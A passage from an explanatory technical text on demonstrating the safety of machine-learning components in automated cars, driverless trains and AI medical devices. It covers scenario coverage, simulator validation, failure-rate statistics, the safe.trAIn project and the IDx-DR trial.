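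The team estimates the residual risk using records of real driving. The shuttle meets a pedestrian crossing the road in low sun once every 10,000 km. In one of every 100 such encounters, the sun has only just appeared, and in tests of that case the shuttle fails to stop one time in 50. The estimated rate is therefore one collision per 10,000 × 100 × 50 = 50 million km. The team's limit for this hazard was one collision per 100 million km, so the design does not meet it.

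The team can calculate the sun's position from the time and a map, so it makes the shuttle slow down before it reaches the gap between the buildings. The failure rate in that case drops to one in 500, which gives one collision per 500 million km, and the design passes. But sunlight reflected from a glass office block can come from a direction that the team's calculation doesn't cover. If nobody thinks of reflections, they stay in the unknown hazardous area and are left out of the calculated collision rate.

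A team that multiplied separate yearly averages for low sun, rush hour and dark coats would also underestimate how often they occur together, because the three coincide in winter.

### Finding and describing scenarios

Regulation 2022/1426 classifies scenarios as nominal, critical or failure. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, and failure scenarios begin with a broken part. Critical scenarios include rare events and conditions that expose a system's insufficiencies. The European Commission's example is low sun glaring into cameras.

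A manufacturer can find scenarios by sorting recorded drives and accident reports, or by having experts reason about what could go wrong. As a starting point, the regulation gives an example table of objects and what they might do. Apart from signs and signals, the table lists 26 events, such as a vehicle cutting in, a cyclist riding on the pavement or an animal standing in the lane. The manufacturer matches each event to a proper response and then adds weather, road layout and visibility.

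Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car in low sun". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, for example a sun 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon and a walking speed of 3 to 12 km/h. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, so a team can run it. The manufacturer has to support its choice of ranges with evidence, such as recorded driving or accident data. For critical scenarios, the ranges should extend beyond values already found in databases, because the worst combination of values has probably not happened yet.

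### Why coverage does not limit what is missing

One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so teams measure how much of each parameter's range they have tested. Under the EU rules, an assessor may examine this coverage and minimum thresholds for it, but the rules do not specify a figure for those thresholds.

A list of scenarios has the same weakness as the grid of conditions for road-sign images. A team that tests all 500 scenarios on its list reaches 100% coverage even if the list leaves out a person lying in the road. The pedestrians in the Commission's example table only cross the road or walk beside it, though manufacturers must go beyond the table. The team can't know what share of all hazardous scenarios it has covered, because nobody knows how many there are.

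The missing scenarios can matter a great deal even if each is extremely rare. Suppose a car has ten common problems, each occurring once per 10,000 km, and 100,000 rare ones, each occurring once per 10 billion km. The team soon finds and fixes the common ones. Together, the rare ones still cause a problem once per 100,000 km, and fixing any one of them makes no noticeable difference. How far a developer can get by fixing one scenario at a time depends largely on whether real traffic looks like this, which is an empirical question.

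### Estimating the unknown part

ISO 21448 suggests ways to explore driving scenarios, including long drives on public roads, randomised inputs and data from vehicles in service, but it has no formula for estimating how much remains unexplored. Engineers can borrow such formulas from other fields.

The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, can also estimate how often a car will meet a new type of encounter. Suppose a team sorts 100,000 recorded encounters into types, and 300 of the types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 300 ÷ 100,000, or 0.3%. The team nearly missed each type it saw only once, so if there are many such types, it probably missed many others. The team can then replay those 300 encounters in simulation. If the car reacts dangerously in five of them, the estimated chance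 that the next encounter will be both new and dangerous is 5 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 20,000.

This method estimates the unknown part, which few other methods do. But it assumes that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic, and the estimate depends on how finely the team defines its types. A team that files "person on crutches" under "pedestrian" will have fewer types that appear only once, and therefore a lower estimate of the unknown part.

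Another method is to have two groups search for triggering conditions separately. If one finds 60, the other finds 50 and they have 30 in common, the second group found half of what the first did. Its 50 are therefore probably about half of all the conditions, which puts the total at about 100. The groups found 80 between them, so about 20 remain unknown. This works only if the groups are independent. Two groups with the same training and the same accident database will think of the same conditions, and their large overlap will make the estimate of unknown conditions too low.

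A program can search for failures by adjusting a simulated pedestrian, the weather and the other cars until the vehicle crashes. This finds failures much faster than random tests, but only those the simulator can represent. For example, a simulator without reflective buildings will never produce glare from an office block.

Driving on real roads does not have this limit, because cars encounter situations that no one wrote down. But it is slow, and demonstrating a low accident rate can require driving an enormous distance.

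### Simulation, track and road together

Regulators ask for a combination of testing methods because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer may use simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). On a track, the car must avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and it must not brake hard for a manhole cover. On public roads, it must handle roundabouts, roadworks and traffic signals.

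The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position, which makes it harder to build a car that performs well only in the test. But a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h is an easy case compared with a running child, so the regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions that can occur in its ODD. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the manufacturer's own scenarios and simulations, which the authority spot-checks. The manufacturer must show that the system does not raise the risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so good results on quiet roads cannot make up for bad ones at crossings.

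A smaller ODD makes all this easier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements and tests for cars that park themselves, as a step towards exempting them from the limit of 1,500 new vehicles per type a year. Such a car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. The manufacturer declares the smallest road user the system can detect, and the tests put an object of that size in eight awkward places, including behind a curve and just after the top of a ramp. Requiring a car to avoid every collision would be unrealistic on a motorway, but it is realistic at low speed in a car park, where fewer things can happen and the car can nearly always stop.

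Systems that only assist a driver come under separate rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with track tests, road tests and monitoring in service, and it has an annex on the credibility of simulation. The wording of each requirement depends on how an assessor can check it. "The system shall" means the system must meet the requirement in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which that is impossible. "Shall be designed to" is used where an assessor can check the design more easily than run a test. The last two wordings are acceptable because a driver remains responsible throughout. According to the European Commission, the regulation's requirements apply in the EU only to vehicles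 fitted with such a system.

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted new rules for vehicles that drive themselves, consisting of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No 185 (text in UNECE, 2026). Manufacturers have to use credible test methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world tests, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. But Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. The session report is attached to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which gives an explanation and examples for each requirement and covers the credibility of simulators.

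The guidance adds no obligations of its own, according to the summary of the May draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026). UNECE (2026) lists a later version for the forum's November session, which is meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules in the same way. Because the rules set so few fixed pass marks, such guidance will probably strongly influence what counts as enough simulation.

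### How a simulator earns belief

A simulated test is evidence about a real car only if the simulator is accurate in the respects that matter for that test. One part of Regulation 2022/1426 covers simulator accuracy, and the central step is comparing simulated runs with real ones.

In the shuttle example, the team would record the real detector's performance with the dummy at sunrise, rebuild the same scene in the simulator and compare the results. The European Commission suggests comparing measures such as the detection rate, positions and speeds over time, and the moment of braking. The manufacturer decides how closely the results must agree and has to justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. Suppose the simulated detector finds the dummy at 19 metres and the real detector finds it at 15. The shuttle needs 14.4 metres to stop at 40 km/h, so the margin is 4.6 metres in the simulator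 but only 0.6 metres in reality.

The comparison between simulated and real images has to use the detector's output, because a simulated image can look perfect to a person and still lack the lens flare or sensor noise that causes detection errors.

The manufacturer also has to state the simulator's limits and uncertainty. It lists the assumptions behind the models and the range of conditions in which it has validated them. It varies the inputs to find the ones that affect the result most. For the shuttle, these might be the brightness of the sun or the reflectance of the coat. It then estimates the uncertainty in those inputs and in the models, and works out how much the result could vary. Better measurements can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not the part that comes from chance variation. If the result is uncertain by 4 metres, the manufacturer needs a safety margin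 that allows for it. The manufacturer puts all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the authority, which may run physical tests to check the complete set of tools.

This part of the regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios outside them, which is very hard to achieve. Comparing the simulator with real tests at five sun angles supports a claim about the angles in between, but it gives little evidence about snow and none about an effect that the programmers left out. Simulation can therefore extend real tests to many more variations of the same situation, but it cannot replace them for a new kind of situation.

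### safe.trAIn's virtual test field

Railways have even more reason to simulate, because test runs on a line in regular service are expensive and possible only to a limited extent. This problem was the starting point for safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led it, with research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV inspection companies as partners. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß describe the project's virtual test field in *Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the train builder Siemens Mobility.

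The team applied the car industry's three levels of scenario to two tasks, detecting people on the track and detecting large obstacles. It drove a test vehicle towards dummy people and dummy cars on the site of a freight railway in Berlin, and another partner produced synthetic data. Software called the virtual test field loads these data, runs the detection system on them, calculates the scores and passes them to the safety case. The whole sequence runs again after any change to the model or the data. The project still needed real tests, and late test data were one reason it took three months longer than planned.

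The TÜV companies found the general approach plausible, with the caveat that it was a prototype. But Röhrig (2025), writing for TÜV Rheinland in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reports that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. The tests were also not convincingly representative or statistically significant, so it was difficult to infer the error rate in service from the error rate in the tests. Röhrig adds that developers can find a learned component's typical errors only through tests. The safety argument therefore depends on tests more than it does for ordinary software, even though tests can never cover every scenario.

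The project added a section to the usual railway safety report for dangerous errors that tests had revealed but the developers could not remove. Such errors can persist because retraining a model to correct one mistake can cause others. In ISO 21448's terms, they stay in the known hazardous area, and something outside the learned component has to deal with them. Röhrig points out that the railway software standard, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4, so an applicant would also have to justify using them.

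Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the safe.trAIn project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, and they know of no publication that has shown this sufficiently. The project also could not demonstrate that the detector was reliable in rare, difficult cases, partly because someone must first identify those cases within the ODD.

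How accurate a simulator must be depends on what it is used for. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German rail industry initiative, compared a simulated train radar with a real one in a laboratory and found that the two differed by less than 2 centimetres in distance and less than 1 degree in angle. The initiative calls these deviations minimal. That is true of the distance error, but an angular error just under 1 degree would be serious on a main line, though harmless in a depot. At 200 metres, an error of 1 degree shifts an object sideways by 3.5 metres, more than twice the width between the rails, so a person standing on the track could appear to be safely beside it.

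Simulation is more reliable for finding errors of logic. In another test, Digitale Schiene Deutschland found that a simulated train returned to normal operation when an obstacle left the sensors' field of view, although the obstacle was still in the danger zone. The flaw lay in the position of the sensors and in the rule for handling objects that disappear, so the simulator could expose it without realistic images. Regulators can reasonably trust a simulator much more readily for this kind of finding than for a claim that a camera will detect a person in low sun.

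### Why medicine uses patient data

Medical regulators rely far less on simulated scenarios for learned components, mainly because recorded cases serve them better. Because a network that reads X-rays does not change them, its developers can run it on thousands of old scans, at no risk to anyone, and see the outputs it would have given at the time. A recorded drive is less useful. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, and engineers need a simulator to calculate it.

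Patients are also harder to simulate than traffic. The physics of a braking car is well understood, but nobody can list all the ways pneumonia may appear in the lungs of people of different ages with different illnesses. A synthetic scan contains only what its makers know about the disease, whereas the test is meant to show how the network performs when the disease appears in ways they don't know about.

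## Test results against a numerical target

A developer can count failures on old medical scans, in staged encounters on a test track or in hours of road driving, and compare the result with a numerical target. EPSF lists the number of tests needed among its open questions. Basic mathematics shows that some targets are easy to test and others practically impossible.

### How many trials without a failure

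Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a component that often fails is unlikely to produce a long clean run. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of n trials would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

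After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. This means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most one such test in 20 would end without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the component's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how likely such a rate was before the test.

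The safe.trAIn project aimed for its detector to fail in no more than 1% of encounters with a person or a heavy obstacle. The exact formula gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the team would need 299 encounters without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. Clinical studies use samples of a similar scale, with hundreds or thousands of patients.

When a target is set per hour, the rule uses hours of testing instead of trials. The table applies the rule to the EU's rail design targets and to an American road target. It also shows how much testing each target requires if one or two failures occur.

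| Target | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% failure on demand (safe.trAIn) | 299 encounters | 473 | 628 |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (rail, critical accidents) | 30 million hours | 47 million | 63 million |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (rail, catastrophic accidents) | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US roads) | 275 million miles | 435 million | 578 million |

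A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would collect 30 million hours in six years and 3 billion in 600.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than the American average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. No developer was anywhere near it in 2016, but Waymo's driverless fleet had roughly reached it by the middle of 2026.

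Railway engineers calculate whether hardware meets the 10⁻⁹ target from the known failure rates of its parts, because demonstrating it by testing would take too long. For software, they follow a development process whose strictness depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). Neither method suits a learned component, because its errors don't come from worn parts and no accepted development process can replace a failure rate. Tests therefore have to supply more of the evidence, even for targets that are far too strict to demonstrate by testing alone.

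### When a failure occurs

One miss in 299 encounters raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to 1.6%, and two misses raise it to 2.1%. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 5,800. A longer test that permits a few misses passes good components more often. With 628 encounters and two permitted misses, the same detector's chance of passing rises to 39%.

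The team has to choose its test plan before it starts. Suppose it intends to stop at 299 encounters if the detector misses none, but to continue to 473 after one miss and to 628 after two. Each stage meets the 95% standard on its own, but the detector gets three chances to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. An assessor who sees only the final count of two misses in 628 encounters cannot tell which plan the team followed, so the file should also include the plan.

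### Which errors to count

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the wrong figure to compare with a safety target because it includes harmless errors. In EPSF's obstacle detector, confusing a tree with a rock does no harm, so the safety demonstration needs separate accuracy figures for "no obstacle" and "smoke".

Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a hypothetical test uses 10,000 images, of which 9,000 show a clear track, 900 show an obstacle and 100 show smoke. A component that labelled every image "clear track" would be 90% accurate but would miss every obstacle and every case of smoke.

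| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 obstacles with the wrong name, such as "rock" for a tree | 45 obstacles reported as "no obstacle" |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 99.55% |
| Obstacles the train would not brake for | None | 5% |

B has the higher accuracy but is far more dangerous, because the train would keep driving towards one obstacle in 20. Mistakes about smoke also matter, because the train accelerates towards a rock if the detector reports it as smoke, and stops beside a fire if the detector reports the smoke as a tree.

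The choice of denominator can also hide how often a detector misses obstacles. In the test, Detector B outputs "no obstacle" 9,045 times, and 45 of those outputs, or 0.5%, are wrong. On a real line, nearly every image shows a clear track, so only a tiny share of the "no obstacle" outputs would be wrong, but the detector would still miss 5% of obstacles. An applicant who gives an error probability per output must therefore also state how often obstacles occur.

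False alarms need a separate limit, because a developer could otherwise meet the 1% objective with a detector that makes the train brake for shadows. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for driverless trains.

EPSF asks for less where a person makes the decision, as when software looks for cracks in rails and suggests maintenance. The developer must then state an expected accuracy but need not guarantee it. However, EPSF assumes that the person cannot correct a false negative, because no warning appears for them to question. The number of missed cracks therefore matters much more than the number of false warnings.

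### How railway researchers chose their targets

The target for a driving function depends on what happens when the function fails. In ATO-RISK, a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, Braband and colleagues set out to derive targets for automated trains. For each function, analysts identify the kind of accident a failure could cause and rate its severity, using categories checked against Deutsche Bahn's accident records. They then take account of barriers, meaning anything else that could still prevent the accident. A scoring table converts severity and barriers into a tolerable hazard rate, which corresponds to a SIL.

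Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues arrived at SIL 1 for some driving functions and, in exceptional cases, levels up to SIL 3. The railway standard EN 50129 sets tolerable rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour for SIL 1 and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour for SIL 3.

The project used scores because Germany lacked the data for a fully numerical analysis. Just a few uncertain inputs can make the result uncertain by more than a factor of ten, which is enough to change the SIL. Thomas and Conrad also note that published analyses of safety objectives for train perception partly disagree. The difference between requiring 299 and 310 trials of a detector matters little when the target may be wrong by a factor of ten.

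safe.trAIn built on this work but expressed its objective differently. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote talk about the project, gives the reason that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The project therefore measured failures per encounter, a quantity called the probability of failure on demand. Zeller treats it as 1 minus recall, where recall is the number of correct detections divided by the number of cases the detector should have found. The aim was to be "overall as good as driver", and the figure of 1% came from ATO-RISK and further analysis.

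Whether a 1% miss rate is low enough depends on how often the train meets obstacles. If it meets d obstacles per hour, the detector misses 0.01 × d per hour. To stay within 10⁻⁵ per hour, the highest rate SIL 1 allows, the train may meet an obstacle at most once in 1,000 hours. For 10⁻⁷ per hour, the highest rate SIL 3 allows, the limit is once in 100,000 hours, or once in 20 years for a train that runs 5,000 hours a year. The same detector could therefore be acceptable on a fenced line but unacceptable on one where people regularly cross the track.

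Thomas and Conrad classify the 1% objective as explicit risk estimation, whereas Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system. For explicit estimation, the applicant has to establish the encounter rate d. In a comparison with a driver on the same line, d cancels out because both would meet the same obstacles. The applicant then has to establish how many obstacles a driver misses.

The 1% figure is a research proposal, and no authority has to accept it. Zeller also points out that safety requirements are the same whether or not a system uses AI.

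### The fatality rate in EU road law

In a footnote to Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission writes that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing automated driving systems to market. It based this figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the residual risk, which must take into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. But the figure in the footnote is only indicative. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Commission left the footnote unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

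The road figure has the same exponent as the rail target for critical accidents, but it limits deaths, while the rail target limits failures of one technical function, most of which may harm nobody. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

To show directly that its vehicles meet the target, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take five years to reach that total. The target can therefore guide design and the monitoring of vehicles already in service, but no manufacturer could realistically prove by test driving before approval that its vehicles meet it.

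### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, test conditions that match use, and a system that doesn't change, and all three requirements are hard to meet with learned components.

A component with fixed weights normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so repeating one test 299 times yields only one result. Chance determines which situations occur, so the team has to draw each situation separately. Suppose the team films ten approaches to a dummy, takes 30 frames from each, and counts the 300 frames as separate trials. If results within one approach have a correlation of 0.9, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces the 300 frames to about 11 independent trials. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then about 24% rather than 1%.

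The test situations also have to occur in the same proportions as in real operation. A detector that misses half of all obstacles at night in rain could still pass 299 trials in daylight. A bound holds only for the conditions the team sampled, so EPSF wants the safety demonstration to guarantee that the system is never used outside its stated speed, light and weather limits. If the 1% objective had to hold separately in each of 12 combinations of light and weather, the team would need 12 × 299 = 3,588 encounters without a miss.

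Finally, the tested system has to be the one in service. EPSF expects developers to freeze the learning when a model enters service, but the inputs can still change. Sensors age, replacements differ in sensitivity, and a new windscreen may have a slightly different tint. Retraining changes the model itself, so a team that finds a miss and retrains needs 299 new encounters. The earlier successes came from a different model, and passing the same encounters again would mainly show that the retrained model had learned them.

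### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use knowledge from before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the test results. Suppose an earlier version of the detector passed 200 encounters without a miss, and the assessor gives each of them half the weight of a new trial. If the prior is otherwise neutral, the team needs about 200 new encounters instead of 299. The result is also easier to use because it directly gives the probability that the miss rate is below 1%.

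Someone has to justify the half weight, because a retrained model may be worse than its predecessor in some situations. Developers also have an interest in an optimistic prior.

When a target is very strict, an assessor's confidence that a system meets it can come almost entirely from the prior, which is what the assessor believed before the test. For example, an assessor might think there is a 90% chance that a system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a 10% chance that it fails at 10⁻⁷. A million hours without a failure would reduce the 10% only to 9.1%, because a system with the worse rate would also be very likely to run that long without failing.

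A more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁴", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. This limits wishful thinking but also saves less testing.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a team can estimate their rate much sooner. Suppose that ordinary traffic has 10,000 near misses for every death. A target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then corresponds to 10⁻³ near misses per hour, and 3,000 hours without a near miss would be enough, compared with 30 million hours without a death.

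A near miss can be defined by time to collision, the time two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or path. The European Commission already uses this measure as a limit in particular manoeuvres. For instance, an automated vehicle turning into a road must leave approaching traffic enough time, assuming that the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². This use is sound because the limit itself describes acceptable driving. Predicting deaths from near misses assumes a stable ratio of deaths to near misses, which is much harder to defend.

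The ratio of near misses to deaths comes from human drivers, who make different mistakes. An automated car may keep long distances and rarely brake hard, yet fail to detect a person lying in the road. It would have few near misses, but a larger share of its dangerous situations would end in a death. If the true ratio were 100 to 1, the same 3,000 hours would support a limit of only 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour. The car's own records can also omit the most important near misses, because the car doesn't record one when its detector misses the person. A separate sensor or a human reviewer has to find these cases.

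A high rate of near misses gives an assessor reason to reject a system long before anyone has been hurt, but a low rate is convincing only after the developer has checked the ratio of near misses to accidents for that system.

### Splitting the target

A developer can also divide a strict target among several parts of the system. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership Europe's Rail, assigns safety integrity levels (SILs) to modules of an automated train after taking existing safety barriers into account. For example, automatic train protection already prevents a train from exceeding its speed limit, so the new modules do not have to provide all of that safety. Because engineers designed these barriers for trains with drivers, Europe's Rail also examined how well they work in automated operation. Some older risk analyses count railway staff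 as a barrier, and a driverless train may remove that protection.

For obstacle detection, the usual way to split the target is to add a second detector. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and may miss one at most once in 100 million hours, the system can miss only 1 in 10,000 obstacles. Demonstrating that rate directly takes about 30,000 encounters. Two independent detectors that each miss 1% would achieve the same rate, and the team could test each one with 299 encounters.

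But dense fog can make both detectors fail at once. If the second misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, the system misses 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. To rule this out by testing, the team must show that the second detector misses no more than 1% of the obstacles that the first misses, which requires 299 cases in which the first failed. Because the first detector misses 1% of obstacles, collecting those cases takes about 29,900 encounters, almost as many as testing the whole system directly.

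## Clinical studies of medical devices

Medical regulators can often judge a learned component by its results, even if nobody can explain how it reaches them. A device that reads photographs of the eye has one narrow task, for instance detecting whether someone with diabetes has a particular eye disease. Specialists can examine the same person to check the device's answer, so the developer can count its errors. These errors are also common enough to measure. If a screening device misses one sick patient in ten, a study of a few hundred patients will reveal it, whereas a car's fatal errors may take hundreds of millions of miles to appear.

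Doctors have long accepted treatments on evidence that they work, even when nobody knows how. They could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works.

### Accuracy, reader and prospective studies

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of a diagnostic device. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A developer can raise either figure while lowering the other by changing how readily the device flags people, so a study has to report both.

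The simplest study runs the device on stored scans with known diagnoses. But these scans may not include blurred or ambiguous ones, and the study cannot show whether staff in a busy clinic can take scans that the device can read.

Many devices only advise a doctor, so the device's own accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final diagnosis. In a reader study, a group of doctors interprets the same scans with and without the device, usually some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Suppose the doctors alone find 80% of tumours and the software alone finds 90%. Together they might find 92%, because each catches some that the other misses. The doctors might also ignore the software and stay at 80%, or find more tumours but send many more healthy people for biopsies. Reader studies are artificial because the doctors know they are being tested, the scans usually include far more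 disease than doctors see on a normal day, and mistakes don't harm patients.

In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients before anyone knows their results and use the device where it is meant to be used. If the trial is also randomised, chance decides which patients receive care with the device, and the researchers compare the two groups' outcomes. This is the most direct way to show that a device improves care. One such trial, ACCESS, tested automated eye screening in young people with diabetes. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, the AI raised the share who completed screening to 100%, an effect that a study of stored photographs could not have measured.

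### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph both eyes. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough, and another then reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease and needs to see a specialist.

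The main evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), a prospective study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. The staff who operated the device had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three experts at a specialist reading centre graded them by majority vote without seeing the device's results.

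The team had fixed its acceptance criteria before the trial. It had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of passing on either measure if the true value was no better than the threshold. For the 819 people with complete results, the counts were:

| | Disease, according to the experts | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device reported disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
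| Device reported none | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The device found 173 of 198 cases. The planned statistical model estimated its sensitivity at 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity at 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The specificity estimate is slightly higher than the raw 556 out of 621 (89.5%) because the team had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases and then corrected for it. The device passed because the lower ends of both intervals were above the thresholds.

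The paper's abstract instead compares the results with 85% and 82.5%, the values the team had assumed when planning the trial's size. The estimated sensitivity is above 85%, but its confidence interval extends well below that, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%.

IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study, as manufacturers usually do, but had little opportunity to influence the result. An outside company locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the images and results from IDx until the end. The statisticians could not see the device's outputs either.

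The trial also had missing results. Forty people had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval that stayed above 75%. For another 33 people, the device never obtained a good enough picture. Ten of them had the disease, and counting those ten as missed would reduce the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%. In practice, a clinic can send such patients to a specialist.

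An almost identical version of the device had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. A regulator who had seen only that result would have expected the device to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selective choice of patients.

A miss rate of 13% is acceptable for this device because the disease usually develops slowly, a later screening may find what this one missed, and the alternative is often no examination at all. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The device also found 37 of the 38 cases identified from the photographs as threatening the patient's sight. The same miss rate would be far too high for safe.trAIn's train detector, which was designed to miss no more than 1% of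 obstacles.

The usefulness of a positive result depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Among the 500 people recruited without the extra selection, 97, or 19%, had the disease. At that rate, about 69% of the device's positive results would be correct. In a clinic where only 5% of patients had the disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 33% would be correct, and the other patients who tested positive would be referred unnecessarily. This is one reason the FDA ties an authorisation to an intended use, in this case testing adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

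The trial provides weaker evidence about differences between groups. The team found no significant effect of race, sex or ethnicity on sensitivity, but the sensitivity estimate for a group with 50 diseased patients would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Only 12 of the 819 people were Asian. The trial also did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight, so that benefit has to be inferred from separate evidence that early detection and treatment prevent blindness.

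### Three routes to the American market

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted how many of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024 had taken each of the three main routes to the American market. Two further devices were exempt.

| Route | For which devices | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
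|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those with a comparable device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 22 (2.4%) |
| Premarket approval | Those in the highest risk class | The same assurance, usually with clinical trials | 2 (0.2%) |

To use the 510(k) route, the manufacturer names a marketed device, called the predicate, with the same intended use as the new device. If the new device's technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The reasoning is that if the older device works and the new one does the same job equally well, nobody needs to repeat the original trial. Tests on stored images often suffice to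 show that the new device does the job equally well.

The comparison becomes less reliable when manufacturers repeat it over many generations of devices. Suppose each new device may be up to three percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 72%, below the minimum in the IDx-DR trial. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can serve as a predicate even after its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled it.

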